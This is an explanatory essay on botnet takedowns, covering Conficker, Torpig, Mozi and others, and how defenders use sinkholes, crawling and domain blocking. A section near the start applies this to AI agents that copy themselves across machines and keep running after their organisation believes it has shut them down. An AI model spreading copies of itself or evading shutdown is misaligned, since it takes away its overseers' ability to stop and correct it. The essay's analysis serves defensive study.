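# Botnet takedowns and what they show about outside control of self-copying software and AI agents

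## Botnets and the four kinds of control

A botnet is a group of infected computers, called bots, that take orders from the same operator, a person or gang usually unknown to the computers' owners. Operators use botnets to send spam, to flood websites with traffic until they fail, to mine cryptocurrency, or to relay other criminals' connections so that they trace back to someone else's router. Some botnets are very large. Conficker, which spread among Windows computers from late 2008, infected millions of machines by every estimate, according to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), a history by a security technologist at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

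Police, security firms and volunteer researchers have long tried to take botnets away from their operators. A takedown is a coordinated action that does this, whether or not anyone cleans the infected machines. The people who carry it out are nearly always outsiders who did not make the software, do not hold its keys, and often do not know who does.

### A day in the life of a bot

Infection comes first. Someone opens a malicious attachment, or an attacker exploits a flaw that lets them run code on a machine without anyone clicking anything. Conficker's best-known route was a flaw of this kind in the Windows Server Service, which accepts requests from other computers on the network. The service copied incoming data into memory without checking its length, so an attacker could send more than the allotted space would hold. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow), and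 the computer ran it as if it were part of Windows. Microsoft published a bulletin about the flaw on 23 October 2008, but many machines went without the fix. Conficker is a worm, meaning software that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, so each of those machines could pass it on.

Suppose a desktop computer in a dentist's office is a bot, infected with malware much like the early versions of Conficker. When the receptionist switches the computer on, the malware starts inside an ordinary Windows process. Without changing anything on the screen, it turns off automatic updates and the built-in security tools and resets the restore point that would let somebody roll the system back to a clean state.

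The malware has no instructions yet and must find its operator. Defenders who get a copy can read any fixed numerical address in its code and block it, as they had done with earlier malware, so this malware instead feeds the date into a formula that produces 250 domain names. Each is a string of random-looking letters with an ending such as .com or .org. The domain name system, the internet's directory, translates domain names into numerical addresses. A formula like this, which gives the malware a new list of names each day, is called a domain generation algorithm. The operator runs the same formula on the same date, gets the same 250 names, and registers one or two of them for a few dollars.

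Through the morning, the dentist's computer looks up the names one by one. Most lookups fail because nobody owns the name. When one succeeds, the computer connects to a command server, where bots get instructions and new code. It downloads a file, checks that the file comes from the operator, and runs it. If the file is a spam program, the computer sends spam until the receptionist goes home. All day, the malware also probes other computers for the Windows flaw and copies itself onto those that have it. The next morning, the formula uses the new date to produce 250 different names.

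In practice, Piscitello found, Conficker's writers did not appear to use the generated domain names routinely, presumably because they had realized defenders were blocking them.

### Sinkholes, signatures and peers

The blocking was possible because every copy of the malware contains the formula. A researcher who takes one copy apart can compute future names as easily as the operator can, and whoever registers a name first decides where the bots that look it up will connect. Defenders usually point the names at a sinkhole, a server of their own that gives the bots no way to reach their operator and logs every contact, which builds up a list of infected machines. The operator still has the advantage, because defenders must secure all 250 names every day and the operator needs only one to get through.

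A defender who owns the domain name that bots contact still can't give them orders if the bots accept only signed updates. A signed update is new code that carries a cryptographic signature made with the operator's secret key. The operator's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint and transforms that fingerprint with the secret key. Every bot carries a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one. The bot computes the file's fingerprint itself and discards the file if the result doesn't match the signed one. Conficker worked this way, using the RSA signature method and the MD6 fingerprint function. The people running its sinkholes could count the bots and keep the operator from reaching them, but could not make them run new code.

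Operators can also do without the domain name system. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass instructions and code to each other, so there is no central server for police to seize. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, describes one such botnet, Mozi, which appeared in 2019 and infects home routers, video recorders and other small connected devices. Each Mozi bot keeps a list of 128 others. A newly infected device finds its first contacts through the public BitTorrent file-sharing network and gets more addresses from their lists. The operator's instructions travel from bot to bot as configuration files, and every bot hosts a copy of the malware for the next victim to download.

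Conficker's writers moved towards the same design in 2009. In the later versions, when one bot attacked another, the attacked machine compared the incoming code with its own. If the two matched, it connected back so the machines could swap files.

### Four abilities

Whether defenders have a botnet under control has no simple yes-or-no answer. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Botnets support this view, since an operator can lose control of a botnet without anyone else gaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, instead combine the capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems into a single quantity, though they acknowledge that it has no agreed measure. A single quantity hides too much about software running on other people's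 machines, so this section treats four abilities separately.

Observability is the ability to see where the copies are and what they do. A sinkhole operator who can tell a hospital that eleven of its computers contacted the sinkhole overnight has a fair amount of it.

Interruptibility is the ability to stop the copies. A technician who wipes the disk of the dentist's computer can stop the copy on that machine. A registry (the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .org) has a weaker form of this control over many machines at once when it blocks registration of the day's domain names.

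Steerability is the ability to make the copies do something the controller chooses. For example, if police seize a command server whose bots accept unsigned files, they could send every bot a program that displays a warning to the machine's owner. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper about language models, distinguishes authorised steerability, where builders and users get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, where attackers elicit behaviour that the builders disallowed. In a botnet, the criminal operator is the authorised party, and police who want to shut it down need what the paper would class as an attack. Signed updates, which are ordinary good practice in legitimate software, therefore seriously hinder defenders.

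Attributability is the ability to trace the copies to a responsible person or organisation. In February 2009, Microsoft tried to identify Conficker's writers by offering $250,000 for information leading to their arrest and conviction.

Having one of these kinds of control does not guarantee having the others. Anyone who can steer a botnet can generally also stop it by sending out code that deletes the malware, but blocking an address to stop a botnet does not let anyone issue a valid command. Attribution sometimes leads to the other kinds of control, if the arrested operator's laptop turns out to hold the signing key. Someone can also steer a botnet without outsiders learning who they are. In late 2023, someone sent Mozi's bots an update that killed the malware and replaced it with a program that had no network activity. Mohammed and colleagues could only say that the sender might have been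 either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities.

### Cutting off and removal

Interruptibility covers both cutting off and removal. Cutting off blocks the link between the operator and the bots, but the software keeps running. Removal stops the software on the infected machines.

If defenders have registered all 250 names for the day, every lookup from the dentist's computer leads to the sinkhole. No spam program arrives, and the operator has lost control of the machine. But the malware is still in memory, and the security updates are still off. The routine that probes other computers for the Windows flaw can run without the operator, because all it needs to infect another computer is the attack code and a copy of the malware, and it already has both. The next computer will run the same formula, look up the same names and reach the same sinkhole, so a botnet can grow while nobody commands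 it.

The cut also lasts only as long as defenders maintain it. If they miss one name on one day, the operator can register it and send a new version to every bot that looks it up, perhaps with a formula that nobody has yet analysed. Piscitello concluded that Conficker's defenders disrupted the botnet's communications, but that the containment was temporary and did not eradicate the worm.

Defenders would prefer removal, but it has to happen on machines that belong to millions of other people, most of whom do not know that anything is wrong. The companies and researchers who worked together against Conficker published free removal tools but, as Piscitello notes, had no way to make anyone use them.

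### What carries the software to the next machine

Whether cutting off also halts the spread depends on how the software travels. Conficker and Mozi are self-driven, meaning each infected machine holds everything it needs to infect another. Over ten months of 2025, well after the shutdown update, Mohammed and colleagues counted an average of 12,501 Mozi-infected devices a day. They saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, which they took as a sign that nobody was maintaining it. The infections they tracked lasted 48.8 hours on average, and half were over within about ten hours. At that average, keeping about 12,500 devices infected takes roughly 6,000 new infections a day. The true figure is lower if the researchers' sensors missed the beginning or end of some infections, but it is still thousands a day. Some of these will be neglected routers catching Mozi again after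 a restart.

Emotet, which spread mainly by email, was mostly operator-driven. Infected computers sent the malicious messages, but the wording, the recipient lists and the malware that the attachments fetched all came from servers that the operators ran or had hijacked. Without those servers, the mailings stop and a bot infects hardly any other computers, although Emotet could also spread across an office network by guessing passwords. Cutting off the operator of software like this nearly stops the spread, at least until the operator builds new servers. Agencies from eight countries seized Emotet's servers in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again, according to the essay *Personality self-replicators*.

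### The question, and why people ask it about AI

Botnets help show which of the four abilities outsiders can regain once the software is loose, because defenders have tried to regain each one on real networks while operators tried to stop them.

The same question now applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In 2026 several teams, including a Toronto-led group in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), reported experiments in which agents spread copies of themselves from machine to machine. Palisade Research wrote in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure it began on, "there is no single off switch". In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judged that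 small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. They expected such a replicator to be hard to shut down because, much like Mozi, it would have no central point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which an organisation believes it has decommissioned its agents, but copies of them keep running elsewhere. Nobody can enforce a shutdown in that case, though the copies' actions still trace back to the organisation that first deployed them. With Mozi, somebody did send a shutdown in 2023, but outsiders never learned who.

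## Observing infected machines: sinkholes and network crawling

Researchers can estimate how many devices carry Mozi on a given day because a bot has to contact other machines to be of any use. It looks for its command server, swaps files with other bots or probes new computers for flaws, and an outsider with a server in the right place can record the contact without breaking into anything.

### Running a sinkhole

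*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) is one of the clearest accounts of running a sinkhole. It describes how a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara took over the Torpig botnet for ten days in early 2009. Torpig was malware that stole bank logins and card numbers from Windows computers.

The researchers first reverse-engineered the malware to recover the formula that bots used to find their command server. Torpig's formula generated far fewer names than Conficker's 250 a day. It combined the week and the year into one name, which each bot tried with .com, then .net, then .biz. If all three failed, the bot tried a name computed from the day's date, and then a few names fixed in its configuration file.

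Torpig's operators usually bought the weekly .com name and sometimes the .net one, but they did not buy far ahead. The research group bought both names for three weeks starting on 25 January, using two separate registrars (companies that sell domain names), and rented servers from two hosting firms known for ignoring complaints. On 31 January an abuse complaint got the .com name suspended, and the bots switched to the group's .net name.

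The group pointed both names at a web server that logged everything it received. Without a particular reply, Torpig bots would have gone on to the .biz name, which the criminals had already registered, so the group's server returned the same short acknowledgement as a real command server. Conficker's defenders did not need to imitate a command server because they held nearly every name on the list.

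Each contact adds a line to the log with the source internet address, the time and a few other details. In January 2013, an hour of Conficker logs took up around half a gigabyte.

The next step is to identify the networks that the infected computers belong to. DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (2015) shows how to do this with a sample of a million Conficker contacts, which took about five minutes to collect. The researcher counts how often each address occurs, then submits the list to a free lookup service that returns each address's autonomous system, a block of addresses that one organisation, such as a broadband provider or a university, runs as a unit. A geolocation database gives the country of each address. In the sample, PT Telekomunikasi Indonesia had the most contacts (79,422), followed by Vietnam's VNPT (79,311). These totals are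 not adjusted for network size, so a very large provider can rank near the top without being especially careless.

The last step is to notify the internet providers, because the sinkhole's owner sees an address and a time, and usually only the provider can match those to a customer. In the Netherlands, nine providers, the .nl registry and the national research network set up AbuseHUB, a clearinghouse that gathers data on infected machines for its members. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, put the members' share of the Dutch broadband market at over 90 percent. A provider that has been notified may still do nothing about the customer's computer.

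### The Conficker logs

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten obtained the Conficker sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). The logs cover 241 country codes and 34,000 autonomous systems.

Many other records of infected machines come from watching what the machines do to third parties, such as sending spam to an address that exists only to catch it. As van Eeten and colleagues explain, data of this sort take in many botnets at once, but some of the senders aren't bots. A sinkhole covers a single botnet and makes very few false accusations, since hardly anything but a bot has a reason to look up a string of random letters. (Curious researchers do turn up. The Torpig group found 114 of them, mostly by spotting requests that no real Torpig bot could have sent, and subtracted them.)

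Conficker's logs have further advantages over those of other sinkholes. Most Conficker bots contacted the sinkholes about once a day, so the logs cover nearly the whole botnet. They also span almost six years, while the sinkhole data in most studies span weeks. When operators still control a botnet, a falling count might mean that people are cleaning their computers or that the operators have moved the bots to a new version that looks up different domain names. The second explanation is unlikely for Conficker because its operators had largely lost control of it early in 2009.

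The sinkhole record is still incomplete. The sinkholes went down from time to time, usually for hours and once for several weeks. Some organisations never handed over the logs from domain names they had registered. A bot behind a firewall that blocks its outgoing connections never reaches a sinkhole. Asghari and colleagues treated these gaps as noise that was not biased towards any country. They excluded Malaysia, where the count dropped and fluctuated for months, most likely because somebody was filtering outgoing traffic for the whole country.

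### Why addresses are a poor count of machines

Sinkhole logs record internet addresses, and the number of addresses can differ greatly from the number of infected computers. In 2009 the Conficker sinkholes recorded 223 million different addresses, although the highest estimate of the botnet's peak was 15 million machines.

Counting the addresses in the log can overstate or understate the number of infected machines. Many providers periodically assign each customer a new address, so one infected machine appears under several addresses. Providers, companies and households also put many machines behind one shared address, so several infected machines appear as one.

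Suppose three providers have 1,000 infected customers each. The first lets customers keep their addresses for months, the second gives everyone a new address every night, and the third puts all 1,000 behind ten shared addresses. Over a week, the sinkhole logs 1,000 addresses from the first provider, 7,000 from the second and 10 from the third. Counting addresses makes the second provider look 700 times worse than the third, even though all three have the same number of infected customers.

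Counting addresses per hour instead corrects for reassignment but not for sharing. Suppose half the machines are switched on at any given time, and each of those contacts the sinkhole within the hour. The first two providers now show 500 addresses each, because almost nobody changes address within an hour. If each of them then cleans up 300 machines, both hourly counts fall to 350, which is the correct 30 percent decline. The third provider still shows 10 addresses before its cleanup and very probably 10 after it.

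Researchers could measure the size of these errors for Torpig because its bots sent an identifier along with the stolen data. The malware computed the identifier from the hard disk's model and serial number, so it stayed the same when a machine's address changed. Stone-Gross and colleagues found 2,079 cases where machines with the same identifier differed in other details, such as the operating system, and they used those details to tell the machines apart. Over the ten days they counted 182,800 bots, which had contacted the server from 1,247,642 addresses.

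| Country | Addresses | Bots | Addresses per bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Ranking countries by IP addresses would have put Italy and Germany well ahead of the United States, which had the most infected machines. One computer went through 694 addresses in the ten days. Counting addresses could also underestimate infections. The group identified 9,336 bots on private networks that shared only 2,753 public addresses, so an address count would have missed more than two thirds of those bots.

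In the Torpig data, the number of IP addresses differed from the number of bots by 1.3 percent on average when counted hourly and by 36.5 percent when counted daily. Hourly counts leave out infected machines that are switched off. On average, about 48,500 Torpig bots were online in a given hour, roughly a quarter of the total.

Asghari and colleagues also used the average number of addresses per hour for Conficker. This was a sound choice because German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep one for months. They could not correct the error caused by shared addresses, so they excluded India, where a comparison of subscriber numbers with available addresses suggested that providers routinely put many customers behind one address. To deal with the outages, they compared each week's worldwide figure with the median of the surrounding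 two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that differed most from it. They then divided by the number of broadband subscribers so that large countries would not rank worse merely because of their size.

Their hourly figure covers an unknown fraction of the botnet. Torpig's bots reported every twenty minutes and Conficker's much less often, so the 1.3 percent can't be applied directly to Conficker. This hardly matters for measuring how fast each country's infections declined, which was what Asghari and colleagues wanted to know, as long as the fraction stays the same over time. It matters more for estimating the number of Conficker machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the anti-Conficker alliance of the same name, commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that in late 2009 there were between five and thirteen million infected computers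 behind about six million addresses. The low end assumes that address reassignment inflates the count slightly more than address sharing reduces it, and the high end assumes that more than two infected machines sit behind each address. DomainTools confused addresses with computers in 2015, when it reported over 700,000 infected addresses and, a few lines later, over 700,000 infected computers.

Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, tried to improve on counting addresses over a short window by using what is known about how long each provider lets customers keep an address. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at NDSS 2023* gives a simplified example in which a provider reassigns addresses every 24 hours, so seven addresses over seven days are probably one bot.

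### Crawling a peer-to-peer botnet

Mozi leaves defenders no domain names to register, but its bots will give their lists of neighbours to anybody who asks.

Mohammed and colleagues crawled the Mozi network for about four months of 2025. Devices infected with Mozi join BitTorrent's public directory under identifiers that all begin with the same run of eights. The crawler searched the directory for these identifiers, requested a list of neighbours from each device it found, and then did the same with the neighbours. It repeated this every five minutes for devices seen within the last day. An ordinary file-sharing program could in principle appear in the results, so the team also checked whether each device returned a Mozi configuration file.

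That check was especially important for Storm, an earlier peer-to-peer botnet that ran on a file-sharing network alongside uninfected machines. Outsiders were also feeding false entries into it to disrupt it, so a crawl without the check would have counted many things that weren't bots. Crawlers can also disturb what they measure, because a bot may add the crawler to its own list of neighbours. Mohammed and colleagues limited this by running their crawler from a single address, which made the crawl slower.

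Researchers can also pose as bots. Van Eeten and colleagues had data from machines that impersonated members of ZeroAccess, a peer-to-peer botnet that committed advertising fraud and mined bitcoin, including the well-connected members that others rely on. The machines intercepted messages about other infected computers and detected around 12,000 addresses a day.

The best identifier available in Mozi is less reliable than Torpig's. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes a crawl from July 2022 to February 2023 that recorded 919,518 Mozi addresses, although the botnet averaged only about 17,000 bots a day. Some of that gap comes from address reassignment, and some from devices losing the infection while others catch it. Identifiers can't fully separate the two causes, because a device that restarts and catches Mozi again gets a new identifier, and different bots sometimes have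 the same one. The researchers counted bots with the same identifier on different networks as separate machines, but they couldn't tell such bots apart within a network. They preferred undercounting bots to overcounting them.

The two measures are more useful together. In March 2025 the number of Brazilian addresses attacking Mohammed and colleagues' sensors dropped. This could have meant fewer infected machines, or Brazilian providers could have moved customers behind shared addresses. At about that time, the crawl data showed a spike in identifiers per address in Brazil but in no other leading country, which points to sharing.

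### Watching empty addresses

Bots that spread by probing random addresses will eventually probe addresses that no computer uses. A network telescope records the traffic sent to a block of these addresses, which no one has a legitimate reason to contact.

Mohammed and colleagues used two kinds of telescope. The passive one covered tens of thousands of addresses and only recorded what arrived. The reactive one covered a little over 2,000 and completed the opening exchange of a connection, so that a device appeared to be there. Mozi sends its attack straight away without checking what it has reached, and the attack includes the command for downloading the malware, which identifies the infection as Mozi.

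The crawler found far more devices than the reactive telescope did. It found 172,706 that never attacked the reactive telescope, which could mean that they weren't spreading Mozi. But all except 6,065 of these (3.5 percent) had sent something to the larger passive telescope. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that nearly every infected device is probing and that their reactive telescope was too small to catch them all. They are probably right, but the evidence is a little weaker than the percentage suggests, because a passive telescope records only the opening packet, which doesn't identify the software that sent it. A neglected router may carry other malware as well, and if its IP address has been reassigned, the packet may have come from a different customer.

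The telescopes miss devices that probe slowly and devices whose firewall or provider blocks outgoing probes. The crawler misses devices that it can't reach through the peer network. The team acknowledged that the average of 12,501 devices a day is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### What a sinkhole can't see

A sinkhole records that a machine made contact, but not what the operator meant to do with it. Nobody ever found out what Conficker's operator intended. The Rendon Group collected theories from people who had spent months on the logs. Some thought the botnet was for rent to spammers, others suspected a state weapon, and a few thought it was a decoy to distract from other malware, including Torpig. Torpig's purpose was easier to see because its bots uploaded what they stole. In ten days the Santa Barbara server received logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions.

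Defenders can also observe a botnet this way only while they hold the domain names. On 4 February 2009, Torpig's operators sent out a new version with a different formula for generating names. They could do this because a separate program, Mebroot, had installed Torpig on the machines and still received their commands through its own servers. The Santa Barbara group had bought three weeks of names but could use them to observe the botnet for only ten days. The Conficker record spans years because registries kept reserving its names for that long.

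### Who keeps the logs

A sinkhole log is a list of computers with known weaknesses, so criminals would want it. Companies could also profit from it, and some members of the Conficker Working Group worried that they would register domain names, record which infected machines connected, and use the records to sell cleanup services, whether or not this helped the common effort.

At first several organisations ran their own sinkholes. In early February 2009 the group decided to gather the data at Georgia Tech, which the competing companies could accept as neutral ground. Access agreements covered the data, and some companies restricted what others could do with their share. China agreed to block the .cn names but kept its own logs, and the exchange of data between China and the United States became a point of conflict. Many in the group felt that researchers made too little use of the data.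 The Rendon Group recommended housing such data at a trusted neutral site, agreeing early on rules for sharing, use and credit, and having a way to monitor whether people follow them.

By 2015, subscribers to a commercial data exchange run by Farsight Security could get the Conficker feed with every address in full. DomainTools masked the last part of each address in the examples it published.

Torpig raised a harder problem because the Santa Barbara group ended up holding other people's passwords, emails and card numbers. They encrypted the recorded traffic, deleted their copies from the rented servers, and worked with providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense to notify victims. Their stated rules were to minimise harm and to collect enough information for notification. They went beyond what notification required by running a password-cracking program on 173,686 of the stolen passwords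 to test their strength. The program recovered more than 40 percent of them in under 75 minutes.

One compromise is to give each network only the records that concern its own customers. This limits the damage from any single leak, but it also means few people can compare countries or providers. Van Eeten and colleagues could do so only because several organisations let them see worldwide data as a favour. Even with this compromise, sensitive lists go to providers whom nobody in the group has met. One member of the Conficker Working Group said, "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust".

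## Cutting off the operator: the Conficker response

Defenders who register a botnet's domain names get a log of infected machines and keep the operator from sending those machines new code. Most of the people who fought Conficker cared more about keeping the operator out. They started within weeks of seeing the same method fail against another botnet.

### The Srizbi precedent

In late 2008 Srizbi was one of the largest spam botnets in the world. That November, internet providers shut down its command servers, which were in a facility called McColo. Srizbi's writers had prepared for this. A bot that lost its server looked up a generated set of four domain names, which changed every 72 hours. FireEye, a security company, worked out the names and registered them before the criminals could.

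The bots stayed cut off for about two weeks, until FireEye decided it could not keep paying to register the domain names. *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (Krebs, 2009) reports that the company stopped registering them on 24 November. The next day unknown people took over the registrations, and Srizbi went back to sending spam. FireEye then contacted the internet providers of infected customers it had seen in its sinkhole, hoping to shrink the botnet.

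The method used against Srizbi worked technically. FireEye could calculate the domain names, and it kept the operators out while it held them. The Rendon Group treats the takedown as a failure that nonetheless proved the method worked. Several people who later organised against Conficker had the unpaid registration fees in mind.

### The first infections

Conficker appeared four days before Srizbi came back. On 20 November 2008, infected computers were probing the network telescope of SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, at a rate of about 3,000 an hour, barely above the background noise from older worms. The rate began to climb at six that evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. By late December, SRI estimated that the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million computers.

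The writers released a second version, version B, on 29 December. It could also spread by guessing passwords from a list of more than 240 common ones and by copying itself onto USB sticks. The writers had also fixed a weakness by including a file that maps internet addresses to countries. Version A had downloaded this file from an outside website, and it spread less well when the site's owner moved the file.

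Security firms lettered the versions differently, which still causes confusion. The letters below are the Working Group's; Microsoft's "Conficker.D" is the Working Group's C.

| Version | Appeared | Names generated per day | Domain endings | What each bot tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | All 250, every 3 hours |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | All 250, every 2 hours |
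| B++ | 16 February 2009 | Same list as B | 8 | As B, but also accepts files sent to it directly |
| C | 4 March 2009 | 50,000 | About 110 | 500 chosen at random, once a day; also swaps files with other bots |

The A and B lists did not overlap, so between them the two versions looked up 500 names a day.

### Registering names by hand

Phillip Porras's team at SRI learned which domain names Conficker would use in the future by infecting test computers and setting their clocks forward. Krebs reports that the team found hundreds of these names already registered by researchers and antivirus companies trying to estimate the worm's size. Few of them were coordinating. One told Krebs that he had put the names of the FBI and Microsoft on some of his registrations while the FBI was investigating people who had recently registered Conficker domains.

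Support Intelligence, a small San Francisco security firm run by Rick Wesson, went furthest. By late January it was registering 500 names a day, at first with its own money and then with some help from Symantec, Kaspersky, Microsoft and the registrar eNom. Microsoft's account, reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, puts the cost of 500 names at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. According to Piscitello, Neustar, the company that runs .biz, called the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" and worried that it depended so heavily on one person. Defenders had faced the same problem with Srizbi, which had a much shorter list of names.

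### The Working Group and the waived fees

A registry can block a domain name far more cheaply than a researcher can buy it, because the registry keeps the master list of names under its ending and can refuse to register one. But the registries for .com, .net and .org had contracts with ICANN that barred them from setting names aside on their own initiative, even strings of gibberish that only a worm would use. They also owed ICANN a fee for each registration.

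On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, an anti-botnet organisation, set up a nine-person mailing list for people working on the problem. The same day, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief. Many of those involved were already due at an ICANN security meeting in Atlanta on 3 February. At the meeting, the registries offered to block the names, and ICANN's managers agreed to consider an exception to the contracts. ICANN also waived its fees, and told the Rendon Group that nobody had ever asked it to do so on security grounds before.

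Three companies (Verisign, Neustar and Afilias) ran all five of version A's domain endings, so a few people could cover that version. Version B added .cc, .cn and .ws, whose registry was already helping. The group expected trouble over .cn, which the Chinese government closely oversees, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly after a public holiday.

The Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February. By then it held every domain name that Conficker A and B would generate over the next ten days. Kaspersky and OpenDNS, which answers domain name lookups for its customers, also calculated a year's worth of names and pointed them all at the group's sinkholes. An infected computer whose owner used OpenDNS would therefore reach a sinkhole even if Conficker's writers had bought the name. This protected only OpenDNS's users.

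### Why the defenders could listen but not command

Millions of infected computers were now contacting the group's servers several times a day to request a file to run. The group could not reply with a removal program because Conficker's signature check would have rejected it.

Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, reconstructed the worm's signature check from its code. Conficker's writers encrypt each new program, using its fingerprint, M, as the password. They attach the signature S = M^d mod N, where N is a very large number and d is an exponent that only they know.

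Every bot carries the public modulus N and public exponent e. It computes S^e mod N from the signature S to recover M, decrypts the program with M, and checks that the decrypted program's fingerprint is M. Without the private exponent d, a defender cannot produce a signature that passes.

The way to get d is to break N into its prime factors. N was 1,024 bits long in version A and about 4,096 in later versions. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, noted that researchers at the University of Bonn had already factored a 1,039-bit number, but that nobody could do this fast enough to help against Conficker. They also considered forging a file with the same fingerprint as a genuine update, so that the update's signature would fit it. That was virtually impossible too, and nobody had ever caught a genuine update for version A to work from.

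When one machine infected with version B attacks another, the victim can fetch newer code from the attacker. A defender could pose as an attacker and offer a cleaning program, but the bot puts that file through the same signature check. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which calls the worm Downadup, explains that the worm's writers required signatures because they knew anyone could otherwise buy one of the many unregistered domain names on its list and steal the botnet.

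The signature check covers only files that arrive as updates. Leder and Werner had found bugs in Conficker that an outsider could exploit, and the Working Group asked them to leave that part out of the published paper. Several people told the Rendon Group that hijacking Conficker would be hard but that some experts and some states could do it. The signatures therefore kept outsiders from commanding the bots through updates, but it may still have been possible to do so by exploiting a bug, at greater risk.

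### B++ and the missed names

Conficker's writers, who held the signing key and so were also its operators, responded within days. On 16 February SRI received version B++. Porras and colleagues compared it with B and found that it changed 3 of B's 297 subroutines and added about 39. Some of the new code let a computer anywhere on the internet contact an infected machine directly and tell it where to download a program. The program still had to carry a valid signature, but the writers no longer needed a domain name to deliver it.

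*Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) dates the release of version C to about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March. A Working Group member noticed it because a computer they had deliberately infected with version B had replaced its own code. Other members soon reported machines upgrading after contacting generated domain names, which means the worm's writers had gained control of at least one of those domains.

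On 10 and 17 March the Conficker Working Group missed domain names it should have registered, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group blames human error, including mistakes in producing the list of names. Its history of the response gives the number of missed names as two in one place and three in another. Three seems more likely, because the upgrades had begun several days before 10 March.

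Nearly a million computers moved to version C. On 19 March one member wrote to the group, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". That was too gloomy, since most infected machines stayed on A and B. It is a little surprising that the writers did not move more of them. Every B machine tries every B domain name, so one open name should reach nearly all the B machines switched on that day. Perhaps the defenders got the names taken down within hours, or the writers' server could not cope with millions of requests, which Symantec points out can overwhelm a server.

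### Fifty thousand names a day

Version C was due to start looking up its own, very different list of domain names on 1 April, so the group had less than four weeks to prepare.

Under versions A and B, holding 249 of a version's 250 names was hardly better for the defenders than holding none, because the writer could still reach the bots through the last one. Version C generated 50,000 names a day, and each bot picked its own 500 at random, so a writer who got hold of one name would reach only about 1 percent of the C machines.

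The share of bots reached grows with the number of domain names, though not quite in proportion, because some bots have two or more of the names on their lists. A bot has a 0.99 chance of missing any particular name and about a 0.99^k chance of missing all k names, so the share reached is about 1 − 0.99^k.

| Names the writers hold on one day | Share of C machines reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
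| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These figures are upper limits. Leder and Werner found that a bot waits 40 to 50 seconds between names, so it needs about six hours to try all 500, and a computer switched off sooner won't finish. Because C machines try their names only once a day, a name that defenders get taken down after six hours reaches only about a quarter of the machines it otherwise would.

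The defenders now had 200 times as many names to hold, although missing one would let the writers reach only 1 percent of the botnet instead of nearly all of it. Missing one name in 250 is an error rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate the defenders would miss 200 of the 50,000 names, and if the writers found and bought all 200, they would reach 87 percent of the C machines.

The larger number of endings mattered even more. Each name's ending was picked at random from the list, so each of the 110 registries had about 455 of the day's names. If one registry refused to help, the writers could reach 99 percent of the C machines by buying all 455 of its names, at roughly the price Support Intelligence had been paying for its 500.

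Conficker's writers could also have reached many infected computers by registering one domain name a day. Symantec estimated that this would reach a third of the botnet within a month, which is slightly too high. If each name reached 1 percent of the botnet, thirty names would reach 30 percent with no overlap, and 26 percent after allowing for machines reached more than once.

Version C required the defenders to handle 1.5 million domain names a month, some of which already belonged to other people. A and B names were mostly 8 to 11 letters long and seldom matched a real website, though one belonged to Southwest Airlines. Researchers at the antivirus company Sophos saw that millions of infected computers would contact the airline's site on 13 March, possibly enough to take it down, and Southwest redirected the name to a Working Group sinkhole. C names could be as short as four letters, and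 Leder and Werner counted 150 to 200 matches a day with names that already had owners. Someone had to check each match because it could be a small business's site or a new command server run by Conficker's writers.

### More than a hundred registries

Most of version C's domain endings were country codes, such as .in for India, and ICANN has no contract that lets it give orders to the registries that run them. Its staff had to persuade the registries one at a time, sending each a list of names to block. Some of ICANN's contact details were out of date, and others led to people with no authority to act. The Working Group wrote a briefing that explained the threat from Conficker and what it wanted each registry to do. One registry said it took the request as a threat.

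National laws on blocking domain names varied widely. Some registries would not block a name without a court order. A few said the blocking the group wanted would break their country's rules, and in several other countries nobody was sure whether it would. At the other extreme, some analysts told the Rendon Group that China had taken over names that already had owners without first checking who the owners were. Piscitello warns that when a worm generates a new list of names daily, even a one-day wait for a judge weakens the response. The wait does the most harm in the weeks after a new version appears. It matters less later because analysts who have the formula can compute names months ahead, and the group later sent registries their lists well in advance.

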